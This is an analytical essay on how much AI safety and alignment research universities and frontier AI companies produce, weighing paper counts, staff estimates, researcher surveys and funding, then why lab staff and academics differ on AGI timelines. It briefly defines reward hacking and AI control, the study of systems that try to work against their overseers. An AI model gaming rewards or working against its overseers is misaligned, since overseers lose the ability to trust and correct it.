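University researchers write most of the published research on AI safety, but the leading AI companies devote a larger share of their published research to it. The companies' lead is small and could disappear if their unpublished research on other topics were counted. Staff counts don't give a clear comparison either, because estimates for the same company can differ more than tenfold. Academics who don't work on alignment tend to say they lack a suitable project, while company staff tend to say they lack a suitable job.

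### Number of papers and share of research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities known for AI research, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out those about "safety and reliability". The universities had 795 such papers and the companies 383.

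These totals don't show which group is more interested in safety, because the universities also published far more on every other subject. Suppose universities publish 1,000 AI papers in a year, 100 of them about safety, and companies publish 200, 40 of them about safety. The universities have written more than twice as many safety papers, but safety makes up 10% of their research and 20% of the companies'. The number of papers shows where most safety research comes from, but the share is a better guide to each group's interest.

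The real figures follow the same pattern. Strauss and colleagues calculate that safety makes up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. They divided the credit for joint papers by number of authors, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. This gives 3,578 university papers, about 430 of them on safety, and 1,527 company papers, about 240 of them on safety.

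Before this adjustment, safety papers make up a larger share of company papers than of university papers, but the exact shares are unclear because the totals are ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as "all generative AI", but these figures reach their overall total of 9,439 only if the safety papers are added to them. In that case, safety's share is 12% for universities and 15% for companies. If the figures already include the safety papers, the shares are 13% and 18%.

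If every paper were an independent choice of topic, chance would produce a four-point gap less than one time in a thousand. The choice of institutions is a more serious limitation. Four of the five companies are frontier labs by Field's definition, and the universities are among the richest and best known in the world. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary software company or a small computer science department.

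The safety and reliability category is also much wider than alignment. It includes research on ethics and bias, which only academics were still pursuing by 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues. The companies concentrated on testing models and "model alignment", so their lead in alignment research alone may be larger than four points. But model alignment here includes training a chatbot on human feedback, which also makes it a better product. A company could publish a lot of this research without any interest in systems far more capable than today's.

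A few narrower topics make up a similar share of university and company papers. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to persuasion, addiction, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They found 16 university papers and six company papers, about 0.4% of each sector's output.

### Wider and narrower counts

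The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has a much larger database. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO trained a machine-learning model to find articles on safety, security and related concerns, using a deliberately broad definition. The model found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

According to ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon published the most safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588). The most productive company published 363. American authors contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The counts for the ten most productive companies add up to 1,787, or about 3% of that total. Their actual share may be lower, because a joint article counts in full for every organisation on it.

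Companies' low share of AI safety papers may simply reflect their low share of all AI papers, so it doesn't show that they neglect safety. In *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, Poleg finds that companies take part in only a small minority of AI papers on any subject, even counting every paper with at least one company author.

ETO's list of the ten leading companies includes Bosch, with 93 articles, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. One likely reason is that ETO's broad definition can cover the reliability of industrial systems. Another is that some labs publish much of their research on their own websites. OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect Anthropic's papers from the company's site.

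A narrower count covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main machine-learning conferences. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers they accepted in 2019 and 8.3% so far in 2026, with NeurIPS not yet included. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and ordinary reliability. The result is closer to a count of alignment research than ETO's is, but it leaves out the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears.

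In the conference data, a lab's share of safety papers also depends on how joint papers are counted. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of about 2,300 safety papers, but it led only 42 of them. OpenAI has authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three labs together contributed to at most about 10% of the papers. The rest came from universities, nonprofits and other companies, in proportions that nobody has published.

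### What companies don't publish

Frontier labs have a commercial reason to keep their best methods for building more capable models secret. They have less reason to hide safety research, which can improve their reputation and seldom helps a competitor. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes all the safety research but only a third of the rest:

| | Safety | Other | Safety's share |
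|---|---|---|---|
| All research projects | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Published projects | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Judging this company by its publications would overstate its commitment to safety by a factor of two and a half. If it published even less of its capabilities research, the safety share of its publications would rise further, even if everyone there kept doing the same work.

Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of the companies' papers were on safety, compared with 12% of the universities'. Secrecy could explain this gap. If the companies published all their safety research but held back 28% of their other research, then for every 100 papers they published, they produced 16 on safety and about 117 on other subjects, which makes safety 12% of the total. A company that competes on the quality of its models could easily hold back that much.

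Companies may also withhold safety research. Lennart Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, reports that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If a company withholds the same proportion of its safety research as of its other research, the safety share of its publications is still accurate, but the number of safety papers understates how much safety research it does. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

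Finke tried to measure what share of individual labs' publications was about safety by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which the analysis didn't cover. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research, which makes its safety share look small however many people there work on alignment.

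### How many people work on safety

Unlike publication counts, headcounts include staff whose research is unpublished. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that four labs had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

This 3.4% is far below safety's 16% share of company papers. We would expect some difference, because the two figures cover different companies and the employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who never write papers. But the gap is another reason not to infer what a company's staff do from its publications.

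Estimates of the labs' safety staff vary widely with the definition of safety work. A September 2025 estimate, limited to technical research at organisations focused on safety, put the number at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and five for Meta, for a total of 90. The labs together may have more than 500 people on alignment if we include everyone who trains models to behave as intended before release.

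The September 2025 estimate lists university groups totalling about 130 people, more than the 90 at the four labs. Most of the remaining 400 worked at nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes, so comparing academia with industry leaves out much of the field. The university figure is probably too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the ten listed, and said that many academics do safety research in groups that don't use that label.

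Companies differ widely in how much safety research they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A panel of seven experts, six of them with university posts, graded nine companies on "existential safety", which covers their strategy, internal monitoring, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, and six companies received an F. The index doesn't grade universities, so we can't use it to compare them with companies.

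### Why interested people hadn't started

Gates's interviews included 13 researchers who were interested in alignment research but weren't doing any, a group that counts of papers and people miss. Almost all said they would need to learn more about the problem, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Ten of the 13 were academics, so these reasons mostly describe what keeps academics out.

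Researchers who weren't interested in alignment research often felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. They had other priorities or interests, or thought their skills or position didn't suit the work. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others didn't feel close enough to the forefront of research to contribute. Many assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with the risks. A person can give any of these reasons and still believe that alignment matters.

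Ignorance of the field doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to alignment research, because people who had heard of AI alignment were no more interested in taking it up than people who hadn't. Of those who had heard of it, 36% were interested or already active, compared with 27% of those who hadn't. These percentages fit 9 people out of 25 and 7 out of 26. But three of the nine already did alignment research and had presumably learned the term through their work. Without them, 6 of 22 were interested, which is also 27%.

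Researchers who know the term "alignment" may still not know how to work on it. Gates concluded that researchers wanted concrete problems close to their existing work, and that general philosophical arguments were less useful. A specialist in reinforcement learning, for example, might take up a project on how reward functions go wrong but not know how to begin on "the alignment problem".

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, reached a similar conclusion after speaking to more than 100 academics about AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports his finding that papers the academic community had already accepted made very good starting points. Such papers give newcomers methods to copy and results to improve on, and show sceptical supervisors that the topic can lead to a publication.

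### What academics and company staff asked for

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. Unlike the interviews, the survey compares the obstacles in industry and academia. Eighty-nine people in industry and 31 in academia answered a question about what would help them.

Jafari analysed the responses and found that academics were much more interested than industry professionals in reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects. They were much less interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, and in the "signaling value" of a qualification or post (what it would show an employer). With groups of this size, a survey can reliably detect only differences of about 29 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

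The answers make sense if academics can add an alignment project to their present job while most company staff would have to change jobs. A PhD student who finds a good question can start on it next month if the supervisor agrees, but an engineer who maintains a payment system might have no way to work on the same question during office hours.

Academics were less concerned about funding than industry professionals were, which surprised Jafari. A possible reason is that an academic who already has a salary or scholarship may need little extra money for a first project, whereas a company employee who leaves to retrain needs money to live on and probably gives up a higher income.

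We can't tell from the survey which sector is more interested in alignment. One of its organisers later estimated, from the timing of the responses, that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Programmers may be more likely than professors to watch such videos, which could explain why industry respondents outnumbered academics by almost three to one. The industry respondents may also have had less research experience than the company authors in Gates's sample, and so may have needed internships and qualifications more.

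The same organiser estimated from memory that between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. Even at the lower end, better publicity would have helped one respondent in five without the need for a new programme.

### Working conditions

Academics are usually freer than industry researchers to choose their topics, but they need grants and publications to keep their jobs. A PhD student often depends on a supervisor's grant for a particular project. A lecturer without a permanent post may hesitate to spend two years on a subject that reviewers consider speculative.

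That fear was more reasonable in 2022, when Gates conducted the interviews, than it is now. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers that year and have accepted 999 in 2026, with one conference still to come. But some subjects remain rare. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 are about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to work against their overseers. An academic who needs conference papers may prefer a subject with a longer record of acceptance.

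Academics also have less access to the systems they might study. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have the usage records, safety incident reports and fine-tuning data (from further training that shapes a model's behaviour). Outsiders can usually send questions to a model and read the answers, but not see how it works inside. Universities sometimes arrange closer access through partnerships, but the company typically wants to approve the results before publication. Few universities could afford to train a comparable model.

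These limits affect some alignment research more than others. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is the most common subject among the conference safety papers, with 657 of the 2,328. Academics can do this work on any model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. They can't do it on a company's newest private model, so they may have to hope their findings also apply to larger systems.

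Researchers at frontier labs can often use newer models and far more computing power than academics, but they need their managers to give them time for alignment work and may also need permission to publish. Strauss and colleagues describe company research teams that have become closely tied to product teams. If a product has to launch in six weeks, a manager may want researchers to fix faults that users will notice and leave a more fundamental question for later.

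Some safety staff have left companies because of such pressures. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. Their reasons varied, but the article linked the departures to ethical concerns while the companies were rushing out product updates. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

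People who resign in public aren't typical of their colleagues, and those who are satisfied with their working conditions have no reason to write an open letter. Still, the departures show that a company can lose staff who care about safety. If a researcher moves from a company to a university, company headcounts fall and academic ones rise, even though the researcher's interest in alignment hasn't changed.

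Researchers at other companies may face the simpler obstacle of having no alignment team to transfer to, so they would have to find a job elsewhere. This fits the interest in jobs and internships among industry respondents in 2021.

### Funding, training and access

Several programmes offer the kind of help academics asked for in 2021. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) places newcomers with experienced researchers, who can supply a project as well as advice. MATS led 48 of the conference safety papers since 2019, slightly more than Google DeepMind. Anthropic also runs a fellowship programme. Some participants are university students, so a paper from these programmes can also be academic research.

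Private funders support academics directly. In 120 of the conference safety papers, researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for its support. The Long-Term Future Fund came next with ten papers, followed by the Future of Life Institute with eight. The field depends so heavily on Open Philanthropy that it could shrink quickly if the organisation changed its priorities.

Much of the recent growth in conference safety papers seems to have happened without specialist support. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. Papers without such a link account for 800 of the increase of 945.

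This doesn't prove that specialist funding has little effect. The count covers only organisations on a prepared list, so it can miss an ordinary government grant, and it misses some of the links it is meant to find. Researchers without a grant may also build on methods that funded researchers developed. A funder's name on a paper doesn't show that the money changed anyone's plans, because funders look for people who are already interested. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, by counting how many in each group were working on alignment three years later.

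Funding may not be the first thing newcomers look for. In a survey of 61 participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, the great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Many planned to read more or continue with a degree, and only two planned to seek funding. A grant helps someone who already has a project and a place to carry it out, and many of these participants had neither.

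Companies give some outsiders access to their models for safety testing. The Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI's external testing and Anthropic's commitment to audits by third parties. This access helps check a model before release, but it doesn't necessarily help a professor who wants to investigate their own question, because the company usually decides who gets access and what they should test.

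Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to companies' records. Academics with verified credentials could use limited samples, with protection for users' privacy. Approved auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could legally demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, since the records might otherwise be used against them in court. This would mainly help academics study the systems people use today. Researchers testing a new alignment method would often need to retrain the model as well, which they couldn't do with access to records alone.

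## Why the two groups might differ

The evidence suggests that academic and industry researchers overall differ little, if at all, on AGI timelines, but that researchers at frontier labs may differ more from those at most other employers. Researchers and commentators offer four explanations. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join the labs (selection), or lab staff may see progress that outsiders can't (information). Companies may benefit from making big promises, and academics from criticising (incentives). Labs may encourage talk of AGI while universities penalise it (culture).

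Several of these could be true at once, but they lead us to expect different things when a researcher changes jobs or answers anonymously.

| Cause | Before joining a lab | After joining | In anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future lab staff already expect AGI sooner | Little change | Same gap as in public |
| Information | No gap | Expectations shift as staff see unreleased systems | Same gap as in public |
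| Incentives | No gap | Public statements change, private beliefs don't | Smaller gap than in public |
| Culture | No gap | People discuss AGI more freely and may come to expect it sooner | Smaller gap than in public, though some may remain |

The reason for the difference affects how much weight the labs' forecasts deserve. If lab staff know something that outsiders don't, outsiders should move their own forecasts towards the labs'. But if labs mostly hire people who already expect AGI soon, agreement among a thousand employees mostly reflects what they believed before they joined.

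### Who joins the labs

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that the divide may reflect people's attitudes when they choose a career. Someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. Lab researchers similarly told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs.

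Selection can make a group's forecast too early even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose five researchers study the same evidence and estimate that AGI is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years away, and the right answer is 30. If the two with the shortest estimates join a lab, the lab's average will be 15 years and the others' average will be 40.

*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, an older comparison by AI Impacts, found a large gap between people who choose to work on AGI and other AI researchers. It used predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and took from each the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among people working on AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least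 optimistic by at least sixty.

AI Impacts named both selection and better information as possible causes. Selection seems more likely here, because futurists, who had no special access to research, had a median of 2031, even earlier than the AGI researchers. The predictions also predate large language models, so the AGI researchers can't have been reacting to an unreleased one. But the comparison is by research topic, not employer, and the predictions span at least twelve years. A collection of statements may also overrepresent people with striking opinions.

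Career statistics suggest that selection by belief can't be very strong across industry as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024. Of these, 288 (65%) went to industry and 145 (33%) to academia. In 2022, industry took 280 of 362 (77%). The number entering industry barely changed over those two years, while the number entering academia nearly doubled.

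A sector that hires most graduates can't be very selective about their beliefs. For example, if 20 out of 100 graduates expect AGI within ten years, and companies hire 65 of the 100, including all 20, only 31% of the company recruits will have short timelines. But a lab that hires five people could choose all of them from the 20. Selection could therefore make frontier labs very unusual while affecting the rest of industry much less.

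Researchers also join companies for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as salary, and those who do may hold any view about it. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Earnings rose by 63% for those who moved permanently from academia to industry, compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia. The recent increase in such moves came mainly from young researchers joining firms that were at least twenty years old and had at least 1,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

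Not everyone at frontier labs believes in AGI. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that coworkers discuss these scenarios at work even if they don't believe in it. Where believers are more likely to end up at labs, that doesn't show they are wrong. Some may have joined a lab because they understood the early evidence better than their classmates did.

### What lab staff see

A former lab researcher in the same study thought direct experience explained much of the difference, because people inside the labs remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, as well as the objections that "just turned out to be false". A current lab researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of what was happening than many politicians and members of the public.

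According to Field and colleagues, decades of unfulfilled promises have shaped the scepticism in universities. Professors remember enthusiasts who were wrong about earlier methods, just as lab researchers remember critics who were wrong about language models. These failures were real, but neither group has seen a representative sample of past predictions.

Lab staff see some results before outsiders do, which could explain a gap of a few years between the two groups' forecasts, but hardly one of several decades. In the ESPAI surveys, the combined forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months to October 2023, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. If new systems caused those shifts, and lab staff see such systems six months before everyone else, their forecast dates would be about five years earlier than outsiders' in the first period and two years earlier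 in the second.

Inside information doesn't have to shorten timelines either. Lab staff also see failed training runs and methods that stopped improving, which companies have little reason to publish. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path to automated AI research, so what they had seen didn't convince all of them that the path was clear. Alternatively, doubters may be more likely to leave the labs, or people may lose confidence once they stop hearing about the subject every day.

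Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, in a survey of forecasts for that year, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. If short timelines came from better information, the people who hold them should have made more accurate forecasts.

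This comparison divides people by timeline, not employer, so it doesn't directly test lab staff. It also shows a problem with using scored forecasts to settle the dispute. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline, because they think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards HLMI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. Showing both men the same unreleased model might not bring their timelines much closer together.

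### What each side gains from its claims

Kersting, the professor in Darmstadt, attributed the difference to incentives, telling Barfield that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". He thought this applied even to their warnings, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes the public dependent on it. Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues also pointed out that labs answer to investors, while academics answer to reviewers.

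Lab researchers replied that academics have incentives too. One said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. This is weaker evidence than an academic's own account would be, because it comes from a company employee. Still, a junior researcher who needs a grant may well find it safer to criticise a bold forecast than to make one.

Incentives should distort executives' statements most, and lab leaders' predictions are far bolder than most forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. But selection could produce the same result, because people who found companies to build AGI probably expected it, even before they had investors to persuade, to arrive unusually soon.

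The divide in the interviews is evidence that incentives aren't the whole explanation. Field and colleagues made participants anonymous by default and let them review their quotes before publication, so a lab researcher had little reason to tailor answers to impress investors. But a financial interest could also affect what people sincerely believe. An employee with most of their savings in company shares may find optimistic arguments easier to accept, and anonymity would not remove that bias.

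It isn't obvious which forecast serves each group best. A company that predicts AGI within three years may attract investors, but also regulators. A professor who predicts rapid progress may lose the respect of a grant committee but gain an audience of millions. To test whether incentives explain the difference between the groups, we would need to compare the same person's public and anonymous forecasts.

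### What people can say at work

The interviewees described culture in more detail than the other causes, and they spoke about their own workplaces. A lab researcher praised leaders who brought up their own worries about self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who bring up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

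A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which someone who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough. The same professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, so a person can evidently work among sceptics without sharing their conclusions. If many academics are like this professor, their comments in seminars will make universities look more sceptical than they are.

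Workplace culture can affect how much thought researchers give to AGI timelines. An academic who never discusses AGI with colleagues may not have a settled timeline. If surveyed, they would have to produce a date on the spot, and the survey's wording may heavily influence it. A lab researcher who has discussed the question every week probably has an answer ready, though it may have come from the same few colleagues.

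Some of Gates's interviewees who said AGI would never happen also gave a date for it. "Never" may sometimes be a habitual answer that people abandon once they discuss the question, though Gates's arguments may have persuaded some of them.

Academics could defend their culture by arguing that reviewers who demand evidence stop many bad ideas. Lab researchers could reply that the same demand makes universities slow to recognise a real change. Each culture may also suppress dissent in its own way. The interviews show that lab leaders encourage people to talk about rapid progress, but they do not show whether an employee who thinks AGI is fifty years away feels equally free to say so.

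### Subfield, age, country and standing

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with employers. A confounder is a characteristic linked both to where people work and to how they answer, and it can create a gap between the sectors or hide one. Subfield is an obvious candidate. Suppose we ask 100 company researchers and 100 academics whether they expect AGI within 20 years. All of them work on either reinforcement learning or computer vision, and these invented results come back:

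| Subfield | Industry: yes | Academia: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Computer vision | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 45 of 100 (45%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Company researchers appear more than twice as likely to expect AGI soon. Within each subfield, though, the sectors agree exactly. The 25-point gap arises only because more of the company researchers work on reinforcement learning. If academics had the same mix of subfields as industry, their overall share would be

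0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%,

and the gap would disappear.

Whether we should adjust for subfield depends on why the mix of subfields differs between the two groups. If people choose a subfield as students and later take whatever job suits it, subfield is a confounder and we should adjust for it. But if companies move their recruits into reinforcement learning and that work shortens their timelines, adjusting for subfield would remove part of the real effect of working in industry.

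Subfields seemed to differ in Gates's interviews. Computer vision researchers were less likely than others to say that AGI would happen (rank correlation −0.33). None of the dozen or so researchers in natural language processing expected it within 50 years. If they were typical of the sample, the chance of that result would be only about 6%. But Gates called the subfield results chaotic and warned against trusting them. Labels based on researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles often didn't match how people described their own work.

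Academics at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to say that AGI would happen (rank correlation −0.27, from 71 people) and to accept both of Gates's arguments about risk (−0.37, from 67 people). The correlations are negative because a lower number means a better rank.

Neither correlation's p-value is corrected for the number of comparisons, which was at least 350. If none of the interviewees' characteristics mattered, we would expect about eight correlations with a p-value as low as the one for belief in AGI (0.024), but fewer than one as low as the one for the risk arguments (0.0018). The link between university rank and accepting the risk arguments is therefore the more credible of the two.

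If standing does matter, it could exaggerate the gap between frontier labs and universities. Suppose labs recruit mainly from leading universities, whose researchers already expect AGI sooner. Lab staff would then differ more from academics in general than from professors at those universities. Field and colleagues partly avoided this problem, since their participants included people from Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

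Age could make industry researchers look more or less interested in alignment research than academics, depending on the sample. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that early-career researchers were more sympathetic to alignment research. The Becker Friedman Institute gives a median age of 37 for AI researchers in industry and 42 for those in academia, but surveys of conference authors reach many PhD students, so the academics in them may be the younger group.

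Country matters too, but the data conflict. ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did. Gates's interviewees working in Asia, however, were less likely to say that AGI would ever happen (rank correlation −0.23). The difference between studying and working in Asia might explain this, as many people who study in Asia later work elsewhere. But very few of Gates's interviewees worked in Asia. The professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, so scepticism in China seems to extend well beyond universities.

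Gates's survey was too small to adjust for all of these characteristics at once. It had 21 respondents who worked only in industry, an average of fewer than two in each of a dozen subfields.

Even a perfect adjustment would leave much of the disagreement unexplained. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and half to each person's own uncertainty. Two people of the same age who work in the same subfield at the same company can still give very different dates.

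### Shorter timelines and interest in alignment

Gates's interviewees with shorter timelines were more interested in working on alignment. Company researchers leaned towards shorter timelines but were no more interested than academics. These findings can both be true, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that 30% of company researchers and 20% of academics have short timelines. In both sectors, half of the people with short timelines are interested in alignment, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Then 32.5% of company researchers and 30% of academics are interested. The gap of 2.5 percentage points is the gap in timelines multiplied by the difference that timelines make:

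(0.30 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.025.

The ten-point gap in timelines produces a gap in interest of only 2.5 points, which is too small for any of the surveys to detect. A small advantage on the academic side could reverse it. For example, if academics are freer to choose their topics, and this raises their interest by five points whatever their timeline, the share who are interested will rise from 30% to 35%, above the 32.5% in industry. Within each sector, people with shorter timelines would still be more interested.

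Interest in alignment may also shorten researchers' timelines. A researcher who takes up alignment will meet many people who expect AGI soon and may adopt their dates. If this explains the link between timelines and interest, a sector that has short timelines for some other reason, such as its investors' expectations, would not become more interested in alignment as a result.

People who expect AGI soon may join a lab for different reasons. Some want to help build AGI, while others fear that someone else will build it carelessly. Both kinds of researcher shorten the average timeline among the lab's staff. To predict how interested the staff are in alignment, we would need to know how many came for each reason.

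The two groups may also differ because researchers choose where to work partly based on their views. If the academics most worried about AGI leave for frontier labs, interest in alignment falls at universities and rises at the labs without anyone changing their mind. A survey that reaches few lab staff would record only the fall. Data on where new PhDs go to work can't show whether this is happening, because they don't record what the graduates believed.

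### Telling the explanations apart

Current data can't show whether the two groups differ because of who joins labs or because of what people learn there, since nobody seems to have published forecasts from the same people before and after they joined a lab. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect repeated forecasts from the same panel, which answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. If enough panellists changed employers between such surveys, the institute could check whether their forecasts changed too.

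A more direct study would survey PhD students before they look for work and again two years later, asking each time when they expect HLMI. A gap in the first survey between those who later chose industry and those who chose academia would point to selection. If the gap appeared only in the second survey, it would point to something that happened at work. The study would have to track individuals rather than rely on lists of conference authors. Many who moved to industry would drop off such lists, since the Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers who make the move permanently write 65% fewer papers a year.

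We can estimate how precise the study would be. Individual HLMI dates in ESPAI had a typical spread of about 34 years. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.8, the spread of the changes would be smaller:

34 × √[2 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 21.5 years.

With the 288 PhDs who entered industry in 2024 and the 145 who entered academia, the smallest difference in changes that the study would find four times out of five is

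2.8 × 21.5 × √(1/288 + 1/145) ≈ 6 years.

That assumes everyone answers both times. If only 40 of the 288 had joined frontier labs, the smallest detectable difference between them and the academics would be about 11 years. A study would need several graduating classes to detect the gap of a few years that earlier access to new models might cause.

If researchers' timelines change after they join a lab, the cause could be information or culture. The release of a major model would help distinguish the two. If lab staff had shorter timelines because they had already used the model, outsiders' timelines should shorten once they could use it too. If the gap stayed the same through several releases, culture or selection would be a better explanation.

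Testing the effect of incentives and culture requires a different experiment, in which a random half of the researchers in each sector answer under their own names and the other half answer anonymously. If the gap between the sectors were much smaller in the anonymous half, public pressure would explain part of it. Asking separately how employers and colleagues would react to an unusually early or late AGI date could show whether researchers feared for their funding or their reputation.
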